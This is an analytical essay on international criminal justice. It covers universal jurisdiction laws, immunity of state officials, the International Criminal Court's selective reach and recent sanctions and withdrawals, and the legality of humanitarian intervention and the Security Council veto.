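Belgium had one of the broadest universal jurisdiction laws. Passed in 1993, it let Belgian courts try serious war crimes committed by anyone, anywhere, even if the suspect had never been to Belgium. In 1999 parliament added genocide and crimes against humanity, and declared that official immunity did not prevent prosecution. Victims could also start an investigation by complaining directly to a judge, so the government had little control over which foreign leaders Belgium investigated.

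In the first trial, in 2001, a Brussels jury convicted four Rwandans living in Belgium, two of them nuns, over their part in the massacres of 1994. People also filed complaints against Ariel Sharon, Yasser Arafat, Fidel Castro and other leaders. In February 2003 Belgium's highest court held that Sharon was immune while he was Israel's prime minister, but that Belgium could continue investigating other Israelis over the 1982 massacre at the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Israel recalled its ambassador. A month later a group of Iraqis filed a complaint against former US President George H. W. Bush, Dick Cheney and Colin Powell over the 1991 bombing of a Baghdad shelter.

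In June 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, said in Brussels that Washington would oppose further spending on a new NATO headquarters there until it knew that American officials could visit safely. Belgium, which had already weakened the law in April, repealed it in August. The replacement law requires a suspect who is Belgian or lives in Belgium, a victim who was Belgian or had lived there for three years, or an international duty to prosecute. In most cases only the federal prosecutor can start proceedings. The complaints against Sharon and Bush ended that September. The Habré investigation survived under a transitional rule, partly because some of the complainants had become Belgian.

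Belgium could have tried the four Rwandans under the narrower law too, so the repeal mainly took away its chance to investigate leaders who were never likely to appear in a Belgian court. Still, a powerful ally secured the repeal within only a few months. Spain, whose judges had pursued Pinochet, narrowed its own law in 2009 and again in 2014, the second time after a judge sought the arrest of the former Chinese president Jiang Zemin.

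### Who ends up on trial

Many prosecutions have continued under these narrower laws. TRIAL International counts more than 160 cases under investigation or before the courts in 2025, with at least 338 suspects and 20 prosecuting countries. There were 34 new cases and 23 convictions that year, including convictions on appeal. ECCHR's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2025* (2025) lists 36 new cases and 27 convictions for 2024. These totals overstate the use of universal jurisdiction because they include cases in which the suspect or a victim is a citizen of the prosecuting country.

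Many of the cases are against former members of Islamic State, Rwandans living in Europe, and members of Syrian militias and intelligence services. TRIAL International concludes that such prosecutions have rarely reached senior political leaders, soldiers from Western or allied armies, or business people. But in 2025 a French court convicted Roger Lumbala, a former Congolese minister and rebel leader, and a Swiss court has convicted The Gambia's former interior minister, who has appealed. Both men had lost power, however, and neither came from a country that could put much pressure on France or Switzerland.

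Part of the explanation is practical. Prosecutors need a suspect they can arrest and witnesses they can interview, and both are easier to find among exiles. A general from a powerful state can avoid arrest by staying at home. The choice of which conflicts to investigate also matters. Belgium, France and Germany opened broad investigations to gather evidence on Syria and Ukraine, but TRIAL International found that they had announced none on Gaza.

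African governments have long objected to selective prosecution. At their request, the General Assembly put universal jurisdiction on its agenda in 2009, after French and Spanish judges had issued warrants for Rwandan officials. The debate has moved slowly. For the session that began in 2026, the Assembly asked a working group to consider how universal jurisdiction "is distinct from other related concepts", according to the UN Sixth Committee's *The scope and application of the principle of universal jurisdiction*.

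### Immunity

Immunity is the main legal barrier, and the leading case arose from Belgium's old law. In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued a warrant for Abdoulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, over speeches that allegedly incited attacks on Tutsis. The Congo sued, and in the Arrest Warrant judgment of February 2002 the ICJ held by 13 votes to 3 that Belgium had violated the minister's immunity merely by issuing and circulating the warrant. The court reasoned that a foreign minister has to be able to travel and work without fear of arrest, and it found no exception in state practice for war crimes or crimes against humanity.

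The judges stressed that immunity did not mean impunity. The minister's own country could try him or waive his immunity. After he left office, foreign courts could try him for what he had done in office "in a private capacity". That phrase was a problem because atrocities committed on behalf of a state are hardly private acts. The court did not decide whether Belgium could claim universal jurisdiction over an absent suspect, because the Congo had dropped the point. In separate opinions, the court's President, Gilbert Guillaume, thought Belgium could not, while Rosalyn Higgins and two colleagues thought it could, with safeguards.

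Germany v. Italy, decided in February 2012, concerned a state's immunity from civil claims. Italian courts had allowed Luigi Ferrini, whom German forces deported to forced labour in 1944, and other victims to sue Germany for compensation. Italy argued that the ordinary rule of state immunity had to give way because Germany had violated peremptory norms. The ICJ rejected this by 12 votes to 3, because it saw no conflict between those norms and immunity. Immunity governs only which courts may judge a state's conduct, so a court that declines to hear a claim does not contradict the ban on deporting civilians to forced labour or declare the deportation lawful.

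Antônio Cançado Trindade, one of the dissenters, thought this separation of procedure from substance was artificial, because a procedural bar that leaves victims without redress in effect protects the violation. Eight judges of the European Court of Human Rights had taken a similar view in 2001, when the other nine upheld Kuwait's immunity against a man who said its officials had tortured him. Six of the eight argued that a lower rule loses its effect when it shields a breach of a higher one, whether or not the lower rule is classed as procedural.

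The ICJ's logic is sound as far as it goes, since a rule about where to sue does not permit anyone to torture. But the dissenters had a point about the result, and the court itself expressed surprise and regret that Germany had denied compensation to a group of the victims. The International Law Commission (ILC) avoided the dispute in its work on peremptory norms. Tladi first proposed that functional immunity, which protects official acts, should not cover offences that peremptory norms prohibit. The Commission replaced this with a clause that left the question open. Orakhelashvili reasonably treats this as a refusal to endorse the ICJ's distinction, but the Commission did not endorse the opposite view either.

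### The exception for officials

The ICJ expressly left criminal cases against officials out of its 2012 judgment, and several national courts have since denied officials functional immunity in such cases. In July 2025 France's highest court held that this immunity did not protect Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank, from charges of complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity. On the same day it cancelled a 2023 arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad because he was president when a judge issued it. Personal immunity, which covers serving leaders, has no such exception before national courts. Assad had since lost power, so the French authorities were able to issue a new warrant before the end of the month.

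The ILC began working on officials' immunity in 2007. Its draft article 7 would leave personal immunity intact but remove functional immunity for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance. The ILC later added aggression, slavery and the slave trade. The article therefore covers at least part of every norm in the annex on peremptory norms except self-determination, which has no matching crime.

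The Commission normally works by consensus, but it had to vote on this article twice. It approved the article by 21 votes to 8, with 1 abstention, in 2017, and by 23 to 4, with 3 abstentions, on 28 April 2026. It adopted all 17 articles on 15 May, with the exception renumbered as article 6, and finished the commentary in July (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026).

The best argument against the exception is that little state practice supports it. Evgeny Zagaynov, the Russian member of the International Law Commission, counted 54 delegations that had commented on it in the General Assembly's legal committee. Only 8 said it was already customary law, and 15 said it was not. The count comes from one side of the dispute, since his assistants reported it in *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission through the Eyes* (Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, 2026), but it suggests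 that most governments had not committed themselves. Brazil complained that over 90 percent of the national court decisions in an earlier commentary came from developed countries, according to a Commission record. Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026) reports that only Sierra Leone had suggested including slavery and the slave trade. The exception probably reflects the law as several European courts now apply it, but it is harder to show that states generally accept it.

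The draft also contains safeguards against political prosecutions (Fife, 2026, *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*). A state that arrests a foreign official must immediately tell the official's government. Before the state applies the exception, its authorities at an "appropriately high level" must find substantial grounds for the accusation. The two states can arrange to transfer the case to the official's own country. Governments began debating the ILC's report in October 2026 and could eventually turn the draft into a treaty.

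### A treaty on crimes against humanity

The ILC completed a draft treaty on crimes against humanity in 2019, and in December 2024 the General Assembly agreed to open negotiations. Under the draft, each party would have to criminalize these acts in its own law and establish jurisdiction over suspects on its territory, wherever the crimes took place. It would then have to extradite those suspects or submit their cases to its prosecutors. Parties could sue one another at the ICJ, though any party could opt out of that clause.

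Under the draft, holding office is no defence to the crime, but the ILC's commentary explains that this does not affect an official's immunity from foreign courts. A party would therefore have to act against a former militia leader living in its capital, but it could not arrest a visiting president.

A preparatory committee met in January 2026 and will meet again from 12 to 15 April 2027. The negotiating conference will sit in New York for three weeks in 2028 and three in 2029, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *United Nations Conference of Plenipotentiaries*. States approved the timetable without a vote, but that does not commit them to any of the draft's duties. Even if they adopt a treaty in 2029, it would not oblige a state to prosecute crimes committed before that state joined, under the ICJ's reasoning in the Habré case.

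## Why does the International Criminal Court reach some accused and not others?

National courts mostly try exiles who have lost power. States created the International Criminal Court (ICC) to reach leaders as well, and its statute exempts nobody for holding office. But a case ends in a conviction only if the court has jurisdiction, no national court is dealing properly with the case, the prosecutor chooses to pursue it, the evidence is strong enough and a government hands over the suspect. A powerful state can stop a case at any of these points, and its allies often can too. Since it opened in 2002, the court has convicted ten people of atrocity crimes, none of whom had led a government.

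### Where cases drop out

The court can normally try atrocity crimes only if they were committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's national. The crimes must also have taken place after that state joined, and no earlier than July 2002. A non-member can also accept the court's jurisdiction over particular events. China, India, the United States, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan have not joined, and more than half of the world's people live in non-member states. The court usually cannot act when a non-member government commits atrocities against its own people at home.

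The court can sometimes reach people accused in a non-member state if part of the alleged crime took place in a member state. Myanmar is not a member, but the prosecutor can investigate the deportation of the Rohingya because Myanmar's army drove them into Bangladesh, which is a member. In March 2026 the prosecutor's office opened an investigation into Belarus on similar grounds. According to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, the office found that alleged crimes such as deportation had taken place partly in Lithuania, a member.

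Three of the five states that can veto a Security Council referral (China, Russia and the United States) are not members of the court. The Council has made only two referrals, of Darfur in Sudan in 2005 and of Libya in 2011. Both times it exempted personnel from other non-member states who served in authorised operations there from the court's jurisdiction, and it left the court's members to pay the costs. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria. The court's president, Tomoko Akane, describes the first conviction from a referral in her *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations* (2026). Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Darfur militia commander, was convicted in October 2025, 20 years after the Council referred Darfur.

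Under the principle of complementarity, the ICC must leave a case alone if a state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. This can work as intended. In March 2026 the ICC's appeals judges left the case against Edmond Beina to a special court in the Central African Republic, which they found willing and able to prosecute him. But the test also favours states with elaborate legal systems. In 2020 the ICC's prosecutor found a reasonable basis to believe that British soldiers had killed and tortured detainees in Iraq. The teams Britain had set up to investigate such claims had produced no prosecutions, but she closed the file because she could not conclude that Britain was shielding the soldiers.

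The prosecutor also cannot pursue every case, and I find the choice made in Afghanistan the hardest to defend. In 2020 judges authorised an investigation that covered the Taliban, Afghan government forces and Americans accused of torturing prisoners. The next year a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, set aside the Americans and the Afghan government forces, citing limited resources and the scale of the crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State. The ICC's *Report on the activities of the International Criminal Court* (2025) still names the Taliban and Islamic State as the focus, and in July 2025 judges issued warrants for two Taliban leaders for persecution on gender and political grounds. Khan may well have been right about the scale, but he set aside the suspects with the most powerful protector, the United States, before any judge had weighed the evidence against them.

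Even accused people who appear in court can avoid conviction if their allies control the evidence. Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto became president and deputy president of Kenya in 2013 while facing charges over violence after an earlier election. Both attended hearings in The Hague. The prosecutor dropped the case against Kenyatta in 2014, complaining that Kenya's government had withheld records. Judges ended Ruto's case in 2016, after witnesses withdrew or changed their accounts amid signs of bribery and intimidation.

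### The record in late 2026

The ICC lists 18 situations under investigation, a "situation" being a conflict or crisis that may produce several cases. In some of them prosecutors have stopped looking for new suspects. The *International Criminal Court case tracker*, an unofficial spreadsheet updated on 12 November 2026, gives these totals for publicly known defendants:

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
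| At large, including some who may be dead or in national custody | 33 |
| In custody or summoned to appear | 2 |
| Convicted | 15 |
| No longer charged, for example because of death, acquittal or a failed case | 27 |
| Total | 77 |

Five of the 15 convictions were for corrupting witnesses in a single case, and the other ten were for atrocity crimes. The two defendants in custody are Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, and Khaled El Hishri, a Libyan whom Germany arrested and handed over in 2025. For every defendant now awaiting trial or judgment in The Hague, about 16 others are at large.

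All ten atrocity convictions come from African situations. The first nine situations on the court's list are also African, and the prosecutor opened the first investigation outside Africa in 2016, in Georgia. But African governments invited most of the nine investigations. Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali and (twice) the Central African Republic asked the court to investigate on their own territory. Côte d'Ivoire accepted the court's jurisdiction before joining, and the Security Council referred Darfur and Libya. Kenya was the only one of the nine where the prosecutor began without a request from the government or the Council.

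This makes it hard to argue that the court imposed itself on Africa, but it points to another kind of bias. A government that invites the court usually wants it to try the government's enemies, and the prosecutor depends on that government to reach witnesses and crime scenes. In Uganda, prosecutors publicly charged leaders of a rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, but nobody from the national army. In Côte d'Ivoire, they charged Laurent Gbagbo, the defeated president, along with his wife and an ally, but nobody from the winning side. Judges acquitted Gbagbo in 2019.

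### Leaders who travelled

In 2009 Omar al-Bashir of Sudan became the first serving head of state to face an ICC warrant. He kept travelling for ten years, including to ICC members Chad, Kenya, South Africa and Jordan. When he visited South Africa in 2015, a local court ordered the government to keep him in the country, but the government let him fly home from an air base. The army overthrew him in 2019, and Sudan has still not handed him over.

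Governments that let al-Bashir go often pleaded immunity, and the legal question is more evenly balanced than the court's supporters tend to admit. Article 27 of the Rome Statute says that official position does not prevent a trial, but Article 98 bars the court from asking a state to surrender someone if doing so would violate another state's immunity. Member states have accepted Article 27 for their own leaders, but Sudan was not a member.

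In 2019 the ICC's appeals judges gave two reasons why Jordan should have arrested Omar al-Bashir, then Sudan's president, when he visited. The first was that customary law has never given heads of state immunity before an international court, and that a government making an arrest at the court's request acts on the court's behalf. The second was that the Security Council had put Sudan in much the same position as a member of the court by ordering it to cooperate. Critics of the first reason reply that the police making the arrest are still national police, and that members cannot waive a non-member's rights. The second reason is much less open to challenge, but it doesn't apply to Russia or Israel because the Council has not referred Ukraine or Gaza to the court.

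The ICC's March 2023 warrant for Vladimir Putin has restricted him more than al-Bashir's did. He stayed away from summits in South Africa in 2023 and Brazil in 2025. But in September 2024 he visited Mongolia, an ICC member that buys nearly all its fuel from Russia. Mongolia received him with an honour guard, and ICC judges later found that it had broken its duty to arrest him. They made the same finding about Tajikistan, another member, which he visited in October 2025.

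The court cannot penalise a member for this and can only report the failure to the Assembly of States Parties, or to the Security Council if the Council referred the situation. The Assembly's bureau invited a Tajik representative to a meeting in May 2026 to discuss future cooperation. In November Tajikistan gave notice that it was leaving the court.

Western governments faced a similar test in November 2024, when the court issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Neither Israel nor Russia is a member of the court, so its jurisdiction in both cases rests on where the alleged crimes took place. The Israeli case has an extra difficulty because many governments did not recognise Palestine as a state when it joined in 2015. Still, the difference in reactions is hard to explain by law alone. Joe Biden, then the US president,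 called the warrant for Putin justified and those for the Israelis outrageous. France had supported the warrant for Putin but said Netanyahu had immunity because Israel was not a member, an argument that would also protect Putin. Hungary received Netanyahu in April 2025 and announced that it would leave the court.

European governments have failed to surrender weaker suspects too. In January 2025 Italian police arrested Osama Njeem, a Libyan official wanted for murder and torture, and within days the government flew him home. Courtroom Mail's *Referral by the Presidency of the International Criminal Court of Italy's non-compliance* reproduces the judges' finding that Italy had neither carried out the arrest request properly nor consulted the court about its legal doubts. No great power backed Njeem, but Italy relies on Libyan authorities to stop migrants from crossing the Mediterranean.

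Duterte is in The Hague because his own country handed him over. He took the Philippines out of the court in 2019, after the prosecutor had begun examining killings in his campaign against drugs. Appeals judges confirmed in his case in April 2026 that leaving does not cancel the court's jurisdiction over earlier crimes. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., at first refused to cooperate with the court, but their families fell out, and in March 2025 police arrested Duterte at Manila airport and sent him to The Hague. He would probably still be in the Philippines if the families had stayed allies. Judges set 30 November 2026 for the opening of his trial on three counts of crimes against humanity.

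### Sanctions, withdrawals and a missing prosecutor

The United States has sanctioned ICC officials since February 2025, and by November 2026 its list included nine of the court's 18 judges, according to Akane. On 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the court itself, freezing any assets the court has in the United States and barring Americans from doing business with it. According to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), one licence lets necessary transactions continue for 180 days, and others cover information technology, pensions and detainees. Lee's *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) quotes Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, as saying, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC."

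The U.S. State Department's legal objection in *Advancing the United States' Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026) is that the court pursues nationals of states that never consented to its jurisdiction. The usual reply, which also underlies the special tribunal for Ukraine, is that a state may let an international court try foreigners for crimes committed on its territory. For example, an American accused of murder in Paris cannot object that the United States never agreed to French law. This reply is less complete for official acts, for which states often claim immunity in each other's courts. But the United States has not applied its objection consistently. In 2023, President Biden ordered officials to share evidence about Russians with the court, although Russia had not consented to its jurisdiction either.

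The US sanctions could cripple the court when they take full effect on 7 April 2027. On 7 December 2026 the court's members unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to 11 states to negotiate with non-members, according to van den Berg's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). The members did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political and military leaders. Russia has also put pressure on the court. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced nine elected ICC officials, including judges, in their absence to prison terms of three and a half to fifteen years.

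Seven of the 125 members are in the process of leaving, which takes a year from formal notice. Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026) lists them as Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (formerly Nauru) and Tajikistan. Their reasons differ. The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger accuse the court of selective justice. Chad announced its departure four days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership (Quell, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, 2026). Venezuela is itself under investigation. Before this wave, only Burundi and the Philippines had left. South Africa, The Gambia and now Hungary have announced withdrawals and then reversed them.

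Some of the court's problems are internal. By September 2026 the court had ousted Khan as prosecutor, after disciplinary proceedings over alleged misconduct, which he denied. His deputies have represented the office abroad, but one had to brief the Security Council by video because the United States refused her a visa.

### Is selective justice better than none?

When Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their withdrawal from the court, they called it an "instrument of neocolonial repression". Mel O'Brien, an international lawyer Quell interviewed, replied that their authoritarian leaders want to avoid accountability. That is very likely true, but their criticism of the court could still be sound.

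The argument is most persuasive on the question of who makes the rules and who must live under them. Law gets much of its authority from treating like cases alike. If the Security Council can refer Sudanese suspects to a court that three of its permanent members refuse to join, and can exempt personnel from other non-member states, then the law looks like something strong states apply to weak ones. Trials might even help strong states by making their choice of enemies look like impartial justice.

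Defenders answer that punishing a guilty commander is not unfair to him just because someone else escaped, and that nobody would free a murderer because the police had failed to catch others. The victims of people who do stand trial also benefit, though the benefit is small. In April 2026 judges awarded mostly collective reparations to an estimated 65,202 people in Timbuktu, in northern Mali, for the crimes of an Islamist police chief. The award was about €7.25 million, or roughly €111 per victim.

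I think this answers the convicted man's complaint but not the complaint about the court. A police force that arrested only members of one ethnic group would lose its legitimacy even if everyone it arrested was guilty. So the claim that an imperfect start is better than none depends on whether the court's reach is growing. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims' Access to Justice* argues that it is, citing investigations in Ukraine, Palestine, Afghanistan and elsewhere and warrants against Russian and Israeli leaders. This is good evidence that prosecutors now pursue more powerful people. But who ends up in custody has changed much less, and Duterte is the only former head of state from outside Africa whom any government has handed over to the court.

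### Bias or weakness?

Biased case selection and an inability to arrest powerful suspects can produce the same list of convicts, but they call for different remedies. Comparing the warrants prosecutors seek with the arrests that follow can roughly distinguish the two. Prosecutors are probably at fault if they never seek warrants against one side of a war despite comparable evidence. If they obtain warrants and governments ignore them, the governments are mainly at fault. By this test, the early record in Uganda and Côte d'Ivoire looks like bias, while the cases against al-Bashir, Putin and Netanyahu show the court's inability to get powerful suspects arrested.

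To reduce bias, the prosecutor could publish the reasons for leaving suspects out, and judges could have more power to review those decisions. The court could also insist on investigating both sides whenever a government refers its own war. These changes would not get Putin arrested, which requires more member states, serious consequences for governments that host fugitives, and banks and software suppliers that American sanctions can't cut off. Proceedings without the accused help a little. In November 2025 judges confirmed charges against Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, 20 years after issuing a warrant for him, but the Rome Statute does not let them try him in his absence.

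The wrong remedy could make matters worse. More power to make arrests would increase the harm if the prosecutor's choices were biased. Dropping cases against weak defendants to balance the numbers would deny their victims a trial without making powerful suspects any more likely to be tried.

The two problems also make each other worse. A prosecutor with few staff has a reason to avoid suspects whom nobody will arrest, and from outside this looks the same as favouritism. Afghanistan may be an example. Publishing the reasons for such decisions would help members see whether a suspect was dropped for lack of evidence or because nobody was willing to make the arrest.

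## Who may use force to stop atrocities, and does the list bind the Security Council?

Courts try people after an atrocity, often decades later, but stopping one in progress may require military force. Self-defence rarely applies when a government kills its own people, so other states need that government's consent or the UN Security Council's authority. Without either, an intervention to stop a genocide can be an unlawful use of force, and perhaps aggression. This gives the Council great power over which atrocities outsiders may stop. In principle, the prohibitions bind the Council too, but no court can make it comply.

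### Do two prohibitions really conflict?

Suppose an army is massacring a minority, the Security Council is deadlocked, and a neighbouring state could end the killing by force within a week. The International Law Commission's (ILC) list includes the bans on both genocide and aggression and does not rank them. The neighbour seems to face a choice between violating the ban on aggression and tolerating genocide.

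Strictly speaking, a state can comply with the bans on both force and genocide by not intervening, because a bystander does not commit genocide. The Genocide Convention also obliges states to prevent genocide, but the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* (2007), which Bosnia brought against Serbia, limits that duty. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it, but only within the limits of international law. This avoids a contradiction by giving the ban on force priority. As a result, a state can obey every rule on the list and still fail to stop a genocide that it could have stopped.

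A narrower reading of the ban on force would also reduce the conflict. If only aggression is peremptory, a limited rescue might violate only the ordinary ban on force. The intervening state could then try to plead necessity, which the ILC rules out for breaches of peremptory norms. Belgium pleaded necessity after Yugoslavia sued it over NATO's bombing in 1999. It also argued that NATO was protecting values with the rank of jus cogens, including the right to life. The ICJ ruled on neither argument because it lacked jurisdiction.

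### The argument for intervening anyway

Supporters of humanitarian intervention want states to be able to rescue another state's people by force without the Council's authority. Their argument runs roughly as follows, with the main objection to each premise:

1. **Atrocity crimes concern every state.** Few governments now deny this. But it may justify only protests, lawsuits and sanctions, and not bombing.
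2. **Sometimes only outside force can stop them.** This is surely true, but governments have to judge it beforehand with poor information, and force can make the killing worse or start a wider war.
3. **The Council sometimes refuses to authorise force for reasons unrelated to the victims.** The record of vetoes supports this. However, the veto exists partly to keep the great powers from fighting each other, and a state that ignores it takes that risk on everyone's behalf.
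4. **In such cases the ban on force must give way.** Some lawyers argue that a rescue does not threaten a state's territorial integrity or political independence, and so falls outside Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. But that article also bans force that is inconsistent with the UN's purposes in any other way.
5. **Conditions such as last resort and proportionality would prevent abuse.** The intervening state would judge for itself whether it met them. Hitler claimed to be protecting an oppressed German minority when he threatened Czechoslovakia in 1938.

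The last objection is weaker than it seems, because states also abuse the right of self-defence and nobody proposes to abolish it. The fourth premise is the weakest as a statement of law. De Beer and Tladi argue, in an article cited by the International Law Commission, that if the ban on force is peremptory, a new customary exception would also have to be peremptory. States are far from accepting such an exception. In 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of some 130 developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. Even governments whose invasions ended mass killing, such as India in East Pakistan in 1971 and Tanzania in Uganda in 1979, justified them mainly as self-defence.

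### Rwanda, Kosovo and Libya

International law allowed the Security Council to authorize force to stop the genocide in Rwanda. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers there when the killing began in April 1994. After Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its contingent, and on 21 April the Council voted unanimously to cut the force to 270. Soldiers and militias killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days. The Council approved a larger force in May, but governments did not supply the troops in time, and the genocide ended when a rebel army won the war.

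The failure to stop the genocide in Rwanda owed much more to governments' reluctance to risk their soldiers than to the veto or the threat of it. Nobody vetoed a draft resolution on Rwanda during the genocide, although *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research group Security Council Report, includes Rwanda among the conflicts in which the veto or the threat of it held back efforts to save lives. A right to intervene without the Council's approval would probably have changed nothing.

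In Kosovo, governments were willing to act but had no authority. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from March 1999 to stop its repression of Kosovo's Albanians. NATO did not have the Council's approval and expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto any request for it. Two days into the campaign, the Council voted 12 to 3 against a Russian draft resolution demanding an end to the bombing. Rejecting that demand did not authorise the bombing, though some lawyers read the vote as tacit approval.

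During the bombing, Yugoslav forces expelled more than 800,000 Albanians, most of whom returned within weeks of its end. NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians. In 2000 an independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. This describes one case fairly but makes a poor rule, because if a good enough cause excuses a breach, each government will decide for itself what is good enough. The commission saw this problem and wanted states to agree on principles for future cases.

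The intervention in Libya had the Security Council authorisation that the one in Kosovo lacked. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. Air strikes stopped the advance within days. The bombing then continued for seven months, until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi.

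NATO governments argued that civilians would not be safe while Muammar Gaddafi held power in Libya. Russia, China and South Africa, among others, objected that the Council had not authorised a change of government. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that a limited operation to protect civilians had drifted into an effort to change the government. The resolution made this easy because it set no end date for the use of force. Once the Council had authorised force, the United States, Britain and France could each veto any attempt to withdraw that authority.

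### What states agreed in 2005

The "responsibility to protect" comes from a commission that Canada set up in 2000, after the failures in Rwanda and Srebrenica and the dispute over Kosovo. World leaders adopted a narrower version at a UN summit in 2005. It covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and UN officials later divided it into three parts:

- Each state must protect its own population from these crimes.
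- Other states should help it to do so.
- If it manifestly fails and peaceful means are inadequate, other states are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case.

This gave no state a new right to use force. The original commission had suggested turning to the General Assembly or regional organisations if the Council failed to act, but the leaders left that out. The commission had also asked the permanent members not to veto a rescue that had majority support unless their vital interests were at stake. Security Council Report notes that the leaders dropped any call for restraint on the veto, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States. The leaders said they were "prepared" to act case by case, which is well short of a duty to act. The main effect was probably to make it harder for a government to claim that a massacre is an internal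 matter.

African states had gone further in the African Union's founding treaty of 2000, which lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Members consent to this in advance, but lawyers disagree about whether that consent makes force lawful without the Security Council's approval. The Union has never used this power. In December 2015 it planned to send 5,000 troops to Burundi, but it dropped the plan after Burundi's government objected.

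### How Libya affected Syria

In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution condemning the Syrian government's crackdown on protesters. The draft did not authorise force, but Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from the experience in Libya. Brazil, India and South Africa abstained.

For Russia, Libya was probably as much a pretext as a reason. Russia armed Syria's government and had a naval base there, and it had already joined China in vetoing drafts on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008. The other governments' distrust seems more sincere, but by February 2012 India and South Africa were willing to vote for the next draft on Syria, which Russia and China also vetoed. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria, ten of them with China. Since 2011 the Council has not authorised force against a functioning government to protect its people.

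### Attempts to restrain the veto

Abolishing or narrowing the veto would require amending the UN Charter, which each permanent member can block, so reformers have asked for promises and publicity instead. The figures for support are from March 2026.

| Proposal | What it asks | Support |
|---|---|---|
| French-Mexican declaration, 2015 | Permanent members agree together not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity | 107 states, including France but no other permanent member |
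| Code of conduct, 2015 | No Council member votes against a credible draft to prevent or end atrocity crimes | 130 states, including France and Britain |
| Veto initiative, 2022 | The General Assembly debates a veto within ten working days, unless it already has an emergency session on the matter | Adopted by consensus |

The two pledges require little change from their supporters among the permanent members, since France and Britain last cast a veto in 1989. The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) has had more effect, because the debate takes place whether or not the vetoing state wants it. Every permanent member that triggered a debate up to March 2026 spoke in it, though none had to. But the initiative has not made vetoes rare. The permanent members blocked seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986. In 2025 the United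 States vetoed two drafts on Gaza, and Russia vetoed two amendments on Ukraine.

In April 2026 China and Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Gaston (2026), in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, found that neither the General Assembly's debate on this veto nor the one on Gaza the previous October led to a resolution. The two countries later vetoed a draft on a sanctions panel for Iran. In the debate that followed, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, admitted that the initiative "cannot substitute" for effective Council action, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

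Counting vetoes also misses drafts that governments weaken or abandon because they expect a veto. In October 2026 Russia and China blocked an American attempt to extend the arms embargo to all of Sudan, as The Jerusalem Post's *US push to expand Sudan arms embargo blocked by Russia, China* reports.

Some governments want to revive Article 27(3) of the Charter, which requires a Council member that is a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. Members have almost entirely ignored this rule since 1960. Bhattacharjee (2026) argues in *The Judge Who Armed the War* that Russia's involvement in Sudan's war obliged it to abstain in November 2024, when it vetoed a draft resolution that the other 14 members supported. Several states circulated a resolution encouraging compliance with the rule, but had not put it to the General Assembly by September 2026. The duty to abstain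 does not apply to coercive measures, so even with full compliance, a permanent member that is a party to a dispute could still veto the use of force.

The General Assembly can also recommend action when the Council is deadlocked. It has recommended force under this procedure only once, in Korea in 1951, and it is disputed whether that added anything to the Council's earlier decisions.

### Is the Council itself bound?

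Under the ILC's conclusion 16, a Security Council decision creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory norm. Article 103 of the UN Charter doesn't change this. It gives members' Charter duties, including the duty to carry out the Council's decisions, priority over their other treaties, but it can't give priority to an obligation that doesn't exist. The rest of the decision remains binding if it can operate separately.

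The commentary makes Conclusion 16 hard to use. It describes an open conflict between a binding decision and a peremptory norm as highly unlikely, and says states should interpret decisions consistently with peremptory norms wherever possible. If that fails, they should follow the ILC's dispute procedure before they act. The commentary expressly says that Conclusion 16 is not a "cover for unilateral repudiation" of binding decisions.

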